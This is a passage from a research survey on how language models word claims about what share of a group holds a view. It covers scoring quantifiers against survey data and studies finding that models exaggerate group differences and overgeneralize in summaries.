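Always using "some" is more than three times as bad as using the model's own words, and much worse than saying nothing, because it implies that views with 80% or 96% support are minority views. The last row shows that the four words are precise enough if a model chooses well among them.

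Most people will find these numbers easier to understand when they are converted into respondents, as Bang and colleagues do for models' stated percentages. If someone estimated the share by asking n randomly chosen members of a group, the expected squared error would be p(1 − p)/n. In the table of eight claims, p(1 − p) averages 0.191. Dividing that by the avoidable error of 0.044 gives 4.3, so reading the model's claims is about as informative as asking four randomly chosen members. If the model always used the closest word, the figure would be about 74. The conversion works only for averages over many questions, since one claim can be close to the truth by luck.

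#### Where the avoidable error comes from

*Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes a classic way to split the Brier score into a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score measures how far each forecast is from the average outcome over the times the forecaster gave it. The refinement score measures how much the outcomes vary around that average. For quantifiers, the calibration score comes from the gaps in the calibration table, while the refinement score comes from using one word for very different shares and from disagreement that no wording can remove.

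In the invented table, 53% of the avoidable error comes from the gaps and 47% from using the same word for different shares. The gaps would close if the model used each word for the range of shares readers expect. Removing the rest would require the model to better distinguish widely held views from less common ones, so that it stops writing "most" for both 35% and 81%.

Readers also disagree, which adds to the error. If the tester scores every reader separately and averages the results, the avoidable error equals the squared error of the readers' average estimate plus the variance of their estimates. The 100 invented readers who saw "most Catholics" gave estimates averaging 73.5%, when the true share was 57%. The error in that average contributes 0.027, and the spread among readers contributes another 0.014. A vague word therefore produces more error than a clear one with the same average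 meaning.

### Scoring text by what readers forecast

The idea of scoring a text by the forecasts readers make from it comes from Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They imagine someone who asks a model an open question, reads the answer, and later faces a related question. For example, a doctor might read a generated clinical note and then give each possible diagnosis a probability.

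"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" defines a model as linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This depends on the reader, so the same text can be calibrated for one audience but not another.

To train a model toward this goal, Band and colleagues used the log score as the reward:

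reward = log f(x, z)ᵧ

Here x is the question, z is the model's text, f is the reader's forecast, and the subscript y selects the probability the reader gave the correct answer. The model's reward is −0.29 if the reader gives the correct answer 75%, and −2.30 if the reader gives it 10%. The researchers first taught Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to include confidence statements in its paragraphs. Then they trained it on this reward, with other models acting as the reader.

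They tested the result on trivia questions with human readers. They used expected calibration error, which groups forecasts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Model | Readers' accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to give correct answers | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Taught to state confidence | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Also trained on readers' forecasts | 60.1% | 0.116 |

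Most of the improvement over the first model came from stating any confidence at all. That model's paragraphs contained no expressions of doubt, so readers took its answers as nearly certain. Training on readers' forecasts reduced the error less, from 0.163 to 0.116, and the 95% intervals overlap slightly. The benefit carried over to short biographies, a task outside the training, where the error was 0.266, compared with 0.601 for the model trained only to give correct answers. Many of the confidence statements were percentages, which leave readers little to interpret, so the experiment is weaker evidence about vague words.

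#### From the chance of being right to a share of people

A tester of quantifiers can keep this framework but needs each reader's estimate of the percentage, so the question should be "What percentage of Democrats hold this view?" instead of "How likely is this claim to be correct?" For claim 4, "most Democrats", a reader might be 95% sure that the sentence is true, and be right, while believing that 75% of Democrats hold the view.

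Claims about what share of a group holds a belief are easier to score than forecasts on trivia questions. A survey measures that share, so each claim has its own error, the difference between the claimed share and the surveyed one. A 75% forecast on a trivia question can only be checked by pooling it with many similar forecasts, because each question has a single correct answer.

Confidence hedges become harder to score. A reader who thinks the share is equally likely to be 20% or 80% and a reader who is certain it is 50% would both give a random member a 50% chance of holding the view, so their squared error would be the same. To find out whether "probably most Catholics" conveys the right amount of doubt, the tester would also have to ask readers for a range and check how often the survey share falls inside it.

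Asking people to rate the sentences would be simpler than asking for percentages, but raters may prefer a crisp overstatement to an accurate sentence. As a compromise, Lu and colleagues fit a proper rule for scoring text as closely as possible to a reference score, such as human ratings. Their rule matches people's preferences better than earlier proper rules for text, and honest reporting remains the best strategy.

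### Who plays the reader

Human readers are the natural choice, but they cost money and need screening. Band and colleagues tried out 117 crowd workers, hired 15, and paid them about $17 an hour. They later dropped five whose agreement with a language model reader, Claude 2, had fallen sharply.

Their task involved whole paragraphs, and reading one sentence and giving a percentage is much quicker. If each judgment takes 20 seconds, having 20 readers judge each of 1,000 claims would cost about $1,900 at the same rate. That is affordable for a published test but not for one a developer runs every day.

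Model readers are cheap, and their overall scores can be close to people's. With Claude 2 as the reader, the fully trained model's calibration error was 0.108, compared with 0.116 with human readers. But Claude matched people less closely on individual paragraphs. Its confidence had a correlation of 0.63 with people's for that model, compared with 0.89 between one person and another. The 0.63 may be too high, because it leaves out the workers who disagreed with Claude most.

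#### Model readers bring their own beliefs

More seriously, a model's judgment of whether a statement is true affects how it interprets the statement. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave people and ten models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely the speaker thought it was. When nobody could know whether the statement was true, seven of the ten models matched the typical human answer better than the average person did.

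The models did worse on statements of general knowledge, where their prior knowledge could affect their answers. The six best models gave the same phrase a value 7 points lower, on average, when the statement was false than when it was true. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed the same tendency, but much more weakly. On another 400 statements, Belem and colleagues found gaps of roughly 6 to 17 points for all but one of the models.

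In a test of overclaiming, this bias could hide the errors the tester is looking for. Suppose 35% of Catholics hold a view, and a model reader's information about Catholics shifts its interpretation of "most Catholics" from 75% to 60%. The avoidable error drops from 0.16 to 0.0625, even though the phrase would mislead human readers just as much. If the model's information about the group is wrong, its interpretation will shift toward the wrong figure instead.

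Using a different company's model as the reader may not help much, because models tend to be wrong about groups in the same ways. In Bang and colleagues' tests on survey questions, when the best model misestimated a share by more than five points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

Models also interpret probability words differently from people when the words appear without a statement. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models on eleven such words and compared their answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the words in the same order as people but generally gave them higher values. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. Asking the models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent between runs, but not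 closer to people.

Petridis and colleagues also devised a check that a tester could adapt to quantifiers. They gave a model a number, asked for a word that expressed it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word meant. GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original on average. Four smaller models were off by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering "50" every time. A model that can't recover a number from its own word for it should not be used to score quantifiers. A model that passes is consistent with itself, but it may still interpret the words differently than people do.

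Human readers can be biased too. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that people read the same probability phrase as a higher number when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. The use of "some" also varied by language in Montero and colleagues' picture test. People used it most often for 21–30% in English, 31–40% in Greek and 0–10% in Catalan, so readers should judge claims in the language the model wrote them in.

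It is probably best to have people read a random sample of the claims and a model read all of them. The tester can then measure how far the model's readings differ from people's for each quantifier and correct for the difference. It would also help to hide the topic from the model, with a sentence such as "Most members of group G hold view V", so that beliefs about the topic can't affect its reading. But the topic may also affect how people read the quantifier, and hiding it removes that effect, which is another reason to keep the human sample.

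### What to report with the score

**The signed error for each group** can reveal opposite errors that an average over all groups hides. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models answering as members of different groups roughly doubled the differences between the groups. Gallup's figures on income tax are 60% for Republicans and 49% for Democrats. If a model doubled that gap but kept the same midpoint, it would put them at 65.5% and 43.5%. The signed errors would be +5.5 and −5.5 points, which average to zero.

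Within a group, errors can cancel in the same way, so the report should give overclaiming and underclaiming separately there too. For the eight invented claims:

| Group | Overclaiming per claim | Underclaiming per claim | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 2.3 points | 2.3 points | 0 |
| Democrats | 11 points | 12 points | −1 point |
| Catholics | 20 points | 2.5 points | +17.5 points |

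The model's errors about Democrats are five times as large as its errors about Republicans, but by signed error alone it seems about equally accurate on both.

**The share of questions answered.** *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) shows why an error figure should be reported with this share. Its system starts from a reference figure and applies the model's adjustment only when a check suggests it will help. On opinion surveys, the system used the model for 74% of the estimates and had a total variation distance of 0.068, against 0.078 for the reference alone. On a transit operator's survey, the distance was lower, at 0.051, but the system used the model for only 2% of the estimates, so nearly all of that accuracy came from the reference.

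A tester can also score unanswered questions by assuming that readers without a claim guess 50% or, better, by asking readers to guess before they see the model's answer. Suppose the model had declined to make claims 5 and 8. The average avoidable error for the other six is 0.011. Counting the two refusals as guesses of 50% raises the average to 0.014, still far below the original 0.044. The lower score is fair because readers would be better off with no claim than with either of those two.

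**The margin of error should treat each question as a unit.** If a tester asks 40 questions and collects five answers to each, the five answers to a question are not independent, because a model that misjudges a topic once will probably misjudge it every time. The usual remedy is the bootstrap. The tester draws 40 questions at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, keeps all five answers to each, and recomputes the score. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the scores is the 95% confidence interval.

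In *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026), a model wrote a note about a passage and then had to answer a question from the note alone. The data had 960 rows but only 240 passages, each used with four models, so the study resampled whole passages. It used the same 20,000 resamples for every model, which makes comparisons between models more precise. Bang and colleagues also kept questions that share their opening words, such as ratings of several politicians, together when resampling.

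Resampling also shows how much a score depends on a few large errors. The worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the squared error of Bang and colleagues' best model. In the invented table, claims 5 and 8 account for 81% of the squared error. A tester should list the claims with the largest errors next to the average.

**The survey's own error.** On average, random error in the survey share adds the survey's sampling variance to a model's squared error:

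expected measured error = (r − p)² + d × p(1 − p)/n

Here n is the number of respondents in the group and d is the design effect, as in the margin of error. With 200 Catholics, a design effect of 1.7 and a share of 35%, the extra term is 0.0019. That is small compared with the error of 0.16 for "most", but the measured error of 0.0025 for "some" could be mostly survey noise. Bang and colleagues subtract this term for weekly polls and their subgroups. A tester should subtract it from the average over many claims, because the result for a single claim can be negative. Signed error needs no correction, since a survey's random errors are as likely to be too high as too low.

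A minimum sample size keeps the correction from growing too large. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) scored a question for a group only if at least 60 members had answered it. That is a low minimum for a test of wording, because with 60 respondents and a design effect of 1.7, the margin of error around 50% is 16 points, which is wider than the gap between what readers here infer from "many" and from "most".

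## What tests of models have found

The evidence on overclaiming is indirect, because no published study appears to have compared the quantifiers in models' ordinary answers with survey results. Most studies test stated percentages or simulated respondents. A few test wording, but they compare it with a source text or a definition of generalizing instead.

Two studies contain parts of a direct test. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) showed 2,046 people statements from a set of 4,407 and asked whether they agreed and whether they thought most people would. Comparing the answers shows how well people judge what most people think, and a tester could ask a model the second question. But many of the statements are everyday inferences, such as what a person who accepts a job intends, rather than the views of a particular group.

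*DeepResearchEval* (2026), a system for checking the research reports that AI models write, includes a claim that only 27% of Americans believe AI has a positive effect on science and medicine. The checker marked the claim wrong because Pew had found 44% for health care. If that is the right match, the claim was 17 points too low. Because the claim gave a percentage, it doesn't show how models use quantifiers such as "most".

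### Models place the American parties too far apart

Jeoung and colleagues used ten questions from the American National Election Studies. Each asks people to place themselves on a scale, usually from 1 to 7, and then to place the Democratic and Republican parties on the same scale. On health insurance, for example, 1 is a government plan and 7 is private insurance. Jeoung and colleagues had six models place the parties, then compared those placements with where Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves.

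They wanted to know whether models describe a party by its distinctive traits. They measured distinctiveness with the likelihood ratio, the same ratio of shares as in the red hair example. In an invented example, 10% of Republicans and 1% of Democrats choose 7, while 30% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats choose 5. The ratio is 10 for the answer 7 and 1.5 for the answer 5. So 7 is the more representative answer, even though three times as many Republicans choose 5. Anyone who pictures Republicans by what sets them apart will place them too close to 7.

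A formula from the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues (2016) measures the resulting exaggeration:

predicted mean = (1 + γ) × own group's mean − γ × other group's mean

If γ is 0, the prediction is accurate. If the Republicans' mean is 5, the Democrats' mean is 3 and γ is 0.5, the predicted Republican mean is 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 6 and the predicted Democratic mean is 1.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 2, so a real gap of 2 points becomes a gap of 4. In general, the predicted gap is 1 + 2γ times the real one.

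| Who placed the parties | γ on the election survey | Standard deviation | γ on the moral questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 1.03 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 1.74 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 2.19 | −0.33 |
| Survey respondents | 0.44 | 1.16 | |

On the election survey, every model exaggerated more than the respondents did. A γ of 0.44 makes a gap look almost twice as wide as it is, and a γ of 1.66 makes it look more than four times as wide. But the standard deviations are large, and the difference between Llama 3 8B and the respondents is too small to mean much. The standard deviations are large partly because γ divides the error by the real gap between the parties. If the real means are 4.2 and 4.0, placing Republicans at 4.5 gives a γ of 1.5, although the error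 is only 0.3 points.

The last column comes from a questionnaire about what people consider when they judge right and wrong. Five of the six models exaggerated less on it, and Llama 3 8B on average understated the difference between the parties. There were no human predictions to compare the models with.

A more basic weakness of the election result is that the models placed "the Republican Party", but the benchmark was where Republican voters placed themselves. The party's leaders and platform may be further from the center than its voters, so part of the gap may be real. The respondents answered the same question about the parties, so the mismatch affects their γ too. The difference between the models' γ and the respondents' is therefore better evidence of exaggeration than the models' γ alone. It is still not conclusive, because a model that knew the parties' voting records better than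 most respondents could correctly place the parties further apart.

#### Warning the models

Jeoung and colleagues also tried three prompts that help people correct this kind of error. In the first, they explained the bias before asking the question. In the second, they asked the model to give reasons. In the third, they showed the model its first answer with the explanation and asked for a revision.

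Another measure of the effect is κ. It is the predicted likelihood ratio of the answer that the model makes most distinctive of a party, divided by the share of the party that really gives that answer. If a model predicts the answer 7 for Republicans 20 times as often as for Democrats, and 25% of Republicans really choose 7, κ is 20 / 0.25 = 80. In the survey itself, κ averaged 18.

Explaining the bias reduced κ from 115 to 27 for GPT-4, from 83 to 22 for Llama 2, from 69 to 22 for GPT-3.5 and from 45 to 27 for Gemini. It didn't help the two models whose κ started below the survey's own figure. Qwen2.5 went from 11 to 10, and Llama 3 8B rose from 11 to 17. Asking for reasons worked about as well. The large reductions don't show that the predicted means moved closer to the real ones, because κ can also fall when a model spreads its answers more widely.

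### Newer models still exaggerate differences between groups

The models in that study are several generations old. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports a newer test that also avoids the mismatch between parties and voters. In it, 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans answered six questions about environmentally friendly shopping and estimated how a typical supporter of the other party would answer. Two chatbots, one instructed to represent each party, then answered the same questions. Both gave more extreme answers than the real partisans did.

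The people made errors too. Democrats underestimated Republicans' environmental attitudes by 1.49 standard deviations, while Republicans misjudged Democrats' by only 0.24. So a bot that exaggerates can still improve someone's view of the other party if it is closer to the truth than that person was.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) tested three models, including GPT-6.1-Sol, in November 2026. It gave each model the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and had the model answer as each respondent. Party accounted for 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's.

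For a yes/no question and two equally large groups that average 50% yes, the share of variation explained by group membership is the square of the gap between the groups. A 20-point gap accounts for 0.2² = 4% of the variation, and a 40-point gap for 16%. In this case, a share 2.5 to 7.6 times too high means a gap 1.6 to 2.8 times too wide, which is consistent with the doubling that Grief-Albert and colleagues found in post-trained models.

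The simulated people were also too consistent. Their answers on unrelated topics, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme of the three models on every measure, so the problem has not gone away. This doesn't prove that stronger models exaggerate more, because GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of each simulated person's questions in a single request, which may have made its answers more alike.

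Other studies from 2026 found the same pattern with other traits. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. If politics and confidence in banks were each measured by a yes/no question that split people evenly, the gap in confidence between the two political groups would be about 12 points among real people and up to 82 in models' answers. A reader of the simulated answers would wrongly conclude that people's views of banks depend heavily on their politics.

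*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models vote as real respondents to the 2012, 2016 and 2020 election surveys. In 2016, Claude chose the Democrat for too few men, by 9.4 percentage points, and too many women, by 8.6 points, so the gap between men and women was 18 points too wide. The gap was 12 points too wide in 2012 and 14 points too wide in 2020. The study tested votes rather than beliefs, but it shows how the exaggeration can arise. Claude chose the same candidate in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, so a modest lean among people with the same profile could become a unanimous vote.

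Models may exaggerate one political side more than the other. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) used six models to simulate more than 1,000 social media users and found that the models caricatured users on both the left and the right, but those on the right more. It compared the models with users' behavior, not with a survey, so it can't show how far the models misstate what conservatives believe.

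### Majority views become nearly unanimous

Models that exaggerate differences between groups usually also understate disagreement within them. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* tested this on two questions from the 2020 election survey, about abortion and about unauthorized immigrants. It divided the respondents by sex, race, education and religion into 395 subgroups, such as Hispanic Catholic men with a graduate degree. It then gave each combination of traits to GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 and recorded the probability of each answer.

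The table shows the share of subgroups in which more than 95% gave the same answer.

| Source of the answers | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | Nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | Not reported as extreme |

The survey figures are also too high. About 6,500 people across 395 subgroups is an average of 16 each, and in a subgroup of 20 or fewer, a single dissenter brings agreement down to 95% or below. Many subgroups therefore count as nearly unanimous only because the survey reached so few of their members. With more respondents, the survey shares would probably fall, and the models would look worse.

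A second problem biases the study against the models. It used the probabilities of the answer tokens, the least accurate of the three methods Meister and colleagues compared. GPT-4 might have described the same subgroups much better if the researchers had asked it for percentages.

The models' answers about a population could also change with how finely the tester divided it. In a survey, the results for women must match the combined results for white women, Black women and so on, but the models' answers lacked this consistency. When GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B received all four traits, the dominant answer overall was that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, but with fewer traits it was that abortion should always be a matter of personal choice.

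The study offers an explanation. Suppose a share p of a group holds a view, and a model gives that view with probability q. The chance that its answer matches a randomly chosen member is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If 60% of a group hold a view, a model that gives that view 60% of the time will match a randomly chosen member 52% of the time, while a model that always gives it will match 60% of the time. A system that learns from matches will therefore learn to ignore the minority. This explanation is more plausible for later training that rewards one good answer at a time than for training to predict text. Text prediction uses the log score, which is proper, meaning that it rewards a model for giving each answer its true share.

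### A small model that barely reacts to identity

Other evidence points the opposite way. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) tested Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, by changing the whole identity in the prompt, for example from a young Democrat to an older Republican. The predicted answers moved by less than 2% of the model's average error, or 3.9% in the version trained to follow instructions. On one question, the real gap between people aged 18–29 and 50–64 was 11 points, but the model's answers moved by only 1.7 points. For most kinds of groups tested, the prediction for one group was no closer to that group's real answers than to another group's.

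Yet the model did contain information about how groups differ. Robbani measured the distances between groups in the model's internal activity and compared them with the distances between the groups' survey answers. Where the match was strongest, the correlation was about 0.6. Predictions read from one small component of the model were 21–31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers.

Robbani's next comparison limits the claim that the model holds far more information than its written answers show. Giving every group the average of the other groups' real answers to the same question was even more accurate than the internal readings. For groups defined by age and party, this average had an error of 0.133, compared with 0.211 for the best internal reading. So the internal reading captured what people in general think about a question better than it captured the differences between groups.

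A model like Mistral-7B tends to understate differences between groups, while newer and larger models exaggerate them. The studies also differ in method, since Robbani used token probabilities and most of the others used written answers. A tester shouldn't assume a model will err in a particular direction.

### Neutral people go missing

Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey answered two questions about vaccines. The models received each person's age, sex, education, income, religion and party. The table shows the results for the statement that vaccines are safe.

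| | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 5% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not stated | 1% | Not stated |

A quarter of the respondents took no side, but the models predicted that almost nobody would. GPT-5.4-mini predicted unanimity where there was only a large majority, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that a sizable share would disagree, eight times the real figure. All three models were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. Claude's average error was 1.62 steps on the five-step scale for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats.

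The models sometimes chose the middle of the scale too often. On confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety, 38% of people chose the middle answer, "only some confidence", but the models put 56–86% of people there. Huang and Lee suggest that "neither agree nor disagree" is different because many people use it to mean that they have no opinion. A model given a person's profile may infer a position for everyone. This is a guess, since the survey didn't ask people why they chose the neutral answer.

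Part of the shortage comes from the method. Huang and Lee used each model's most frequent answer for each person, so an answer that was second most likely for everyone would never appear. But they got much the same result with a single random run, probably because the models rarely changed their answers between runs.

This error could affect a model's choice of quantifier. In this sample, 70% of all respondents agreed that vaccines are safe, compared with 95% of those who took a side. A model that overlooked those who didn't could write "nearly all Americans think vaccines are safe".

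### Summaries drop the limits on a claim

These studies all test what models predict about people, but the best evidence on wording comes from summarization. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific papers from ten models. The paper being summarized gives the correct scope of the claim, so a lack of information doesn't explain a broader claim in the summary.

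Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways of broadening a result: replacing a limited claim with a generic one, changing the past tense to the present, and turning the result into a recommendation. In one example, an abstract reported that disinformation had weakened the participants' belief in climate change, but ChatGPT-4 wrote that disinformation undermines "individuals' beliefs in climate change".

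Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many percentage points higher that share was among the summaries, after a simple request and after one that also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | +69 | +73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +30 | +36 |
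| DeepSeek | +26 | +67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +14 | +26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +4 |

For LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the increase ranged from 26 to 73 points, depending on the model and the prompt. Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common for every model in the table except Claude, and nearly doubled the odds of one across the models. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they did not test this. Asking the models to work step by step made no significant difference.

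The study also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. The ratio of frequencies would be smaller. If half of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, 83% of the models' would have. The experts were writing for other experts, so the gap might be smaller if the models were compared with press releases.

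#### What carries over to claims about beliefs

Peters and Chin-Yee most often saw models change a quantified claim into a generic one, and this form of overclaiming also occurs with opinions. A model that reads "57% of Catholics support the policy" and writes "Catholics support the policy" has dropped the limit on the claim. The risk seems greatest when a model summarizes a poll or an article about one, because the study also tested summarizing, only with different content.

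The study's percentages don't carry over to claims about what a group believes, because they include changes of tense and recommendations, which have no clear counterpart in such claims. The study also compared the models' claims with the original text and did not check whether the broader claims were true. Its newest models date from early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it on current ones, though Peters and colleagues' later finding that ChatGPT-5 often preferred a bare generic suggests that the tendency persisted into at least one later generation. Models may be more careful with people than with medicines, since the twelve models that Abassy and colleagues tested were stricter about generics that described people.

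### How often ordinary answers generalize

Pawar and colleagues come closest to measuring how models word ordinary answers about groups of people. Their audit, FRANZ, examined three small open models' answers to Reddit questions about seven countries. Ministral generalized most often, followed by Gemma and then Llama. This order held in 19 of 21 combinations of country and topic, so it probably reflects a general difference between the models.

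The audit flagged few answers, no more than about 15% for any of the three models, and some of those flags were probably wrong. However, it counted answers rather than claims, and many of the questions, such as those about careers or technology, can be answered without describing any group. If only a third of a model's answers described a group, a rate of 15% would mean that nearly half of those answers generalized.

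The ranking may also be flawed because a larger Llama model did the flagging, and the model it flagged least was also a Llama. Pawar and colleagues tried a different judge, Gemma, on a test set, and the two judges agreed 73% of the time. They did not rerun the whole ranking with another judge.

### Where models do well

Models can sometimes predict what a population believes quite accurately. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) used a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. The survey asked people whether they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change and how many others in their country they thought would. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but people thought only 43% were.

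The models had to predict the second figure, the share that people in each country think would contribute. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Model | Given only the country's name | Also given the share really willing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 |

When given more information about each country, Claude did about as well as a statistical model fitted to the survey. Swapping the countries' names while keeping the other data made almost no difference, which suggests that the models were not just recalling published results.

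GPT-4o mini and Gemini gave too much weight to the real figures and so overestimated how accurately people judge their neighbors. All the models were less accurate for poorer countries and those with less internet access.

This is good evidence that some models can estimate a public's beliefs when asked for a number. But these beliefs were guesses about other people, and the best results came from prompts that supplied the real level of support. The study didn't test whether models can estimate that level themselves, or whether they can distinguish between groups within a country. Models could also understate support for climate action by about 26 points if they learned from people's writing that few others support it and repeated that as fact.

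Other results also suggest that models don't always exaggerate. Gong and colleagues found that direct estimates understated how uniform ideological groups are, which is the opposite of caricature. In the science summaries, none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts, so not every model overgeneralizes.

### Knowledge, wording and readers

The table sorts the findings by whether they concern knowledge, wording or readers. Simulated respondents have a separate row because their wrong answers don't show that a model lacks the right percentages.

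| Question | Most relevant evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model know the shares? | Direct predictions in Powdthavee and Geiger and Jeoung and colleagues | Good for some models and questions, exaggerated for the American parties |
| Do simulated members vary as real ones do? | *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Huang and Lee | Usually not: too much depends on identity, and minority or neutral answers disappear |
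| Does the wording fit what the model knows? | Peters and Chin-Yee on science, Pawar and colleagues on cultures | Many models broaden claims whose limits they can see, but nobody has measured this for opinions |
| What do readers take from the wording? | Peters and colleagues on scientific generics | Laypeople read them more broadly than most scientists do, but the percentages they would infer about a group's beliefs are unknown |

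## How training changes overclaiming and hedging

Developers train a chat model in stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which only predicts text. Post-training usually adds supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Any of these stages could change what a model knows about a group or how it words a claim. The studies so far measure percentages, the variety of a model's answers and expressions of confidence, so they give only indirect evidence of how models use words like "some" and "most".

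### Pretraining on text full of generics

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of web pages, papers and other writing. This rewards it for wording things as the writers did, whether or not they were accurate, so their habits affect how it writes.

*MGen* gives an idea of those habits by counting the generalizations it found in about 50 million documents from a collection meant for training language models.

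| Wording | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Generic | 3,183,293 |
| "Often", "usually", "typically", "generally" or "normally" | 281,898 |
| "Some" | 225,171 |
| "Many" | 188,419 |
| "Most" | 173,021 |
| "All" | 82,752 |
| "Few" | 8,085 |
| "No" | 4,121 |

Generics outnumbered sentences with "most" by 18 to 1. The most common word in the generics was "people", and "women" and "children" were also common. Writers seem to favor generics particularly when they write about people, because "people" was not among the 50 most common words in a sample of 100,000 of the source documents.

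The ratio is rough because it depends on a classifier to identify generalizations. The classifier accepted 52% of the candidates with "most" but only 22% of those with no quantifier. Many of the rejected sentences were about particular things rather than kinds, but if the classifier was too strict with generics, the true ratio is higher. The corpus also doesn't show how many generics are about opinions. Still, a base model that imitates this text well should generalize without a quantifier much more often than with one.

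### Before and after post-training

Grief-Albert and colleagues made the most direct comparison in August 2026, when they tested three base models and their post-trained counterparts. They asked the models the 59 economic questions about the general public, Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

For emulation, the base models continued an interview transcript in which the participant had just said, for example, "I am a Democrat." The post-trained models were told to simulate such a person. The table gives the total variation distance (TVD) from the survey, averaged over the seven conditions.

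| Model | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 0.142 | | |
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.271 |

Post-training improved the estimates in two of the three pairs. In the smallest pair, it reduced the error for the general public from 0.235 to 0.175 but raised it for very conservative people from 0.268 to 0.370. Claude Opus 4.6 had about half the error of an estimate of equal shares. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much post-training contributed to this, because the company has not released the base model. Claude was also less accurate about very conservative people (0.174) than about very liberal ones (0.119).

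Emulation got worse in every pair and every condition. The base models were not especially accurate either, since they beat equal shares in only 11 of 21 comparisons. By Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the order of the answers, they beat equal shares in 20 of 21, so they tended to put answers in roughly the right part of the scale without getting the shares right.

Post-trained models roughly doubled the differences between groups, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size, so an 11-point gap would become about 8 points. Base models were also better at reproducing which groups were far apart and which were close, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained models.

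Some of this may come from the method. The prompts differed between the two kinds of model, and 13% to 21% of the base models' answers were unusable because they strayed from the question. All the questions were economic and dated from 2019, several years before the models' training data ended. The models that took both tests had at most 32 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the largest ones.

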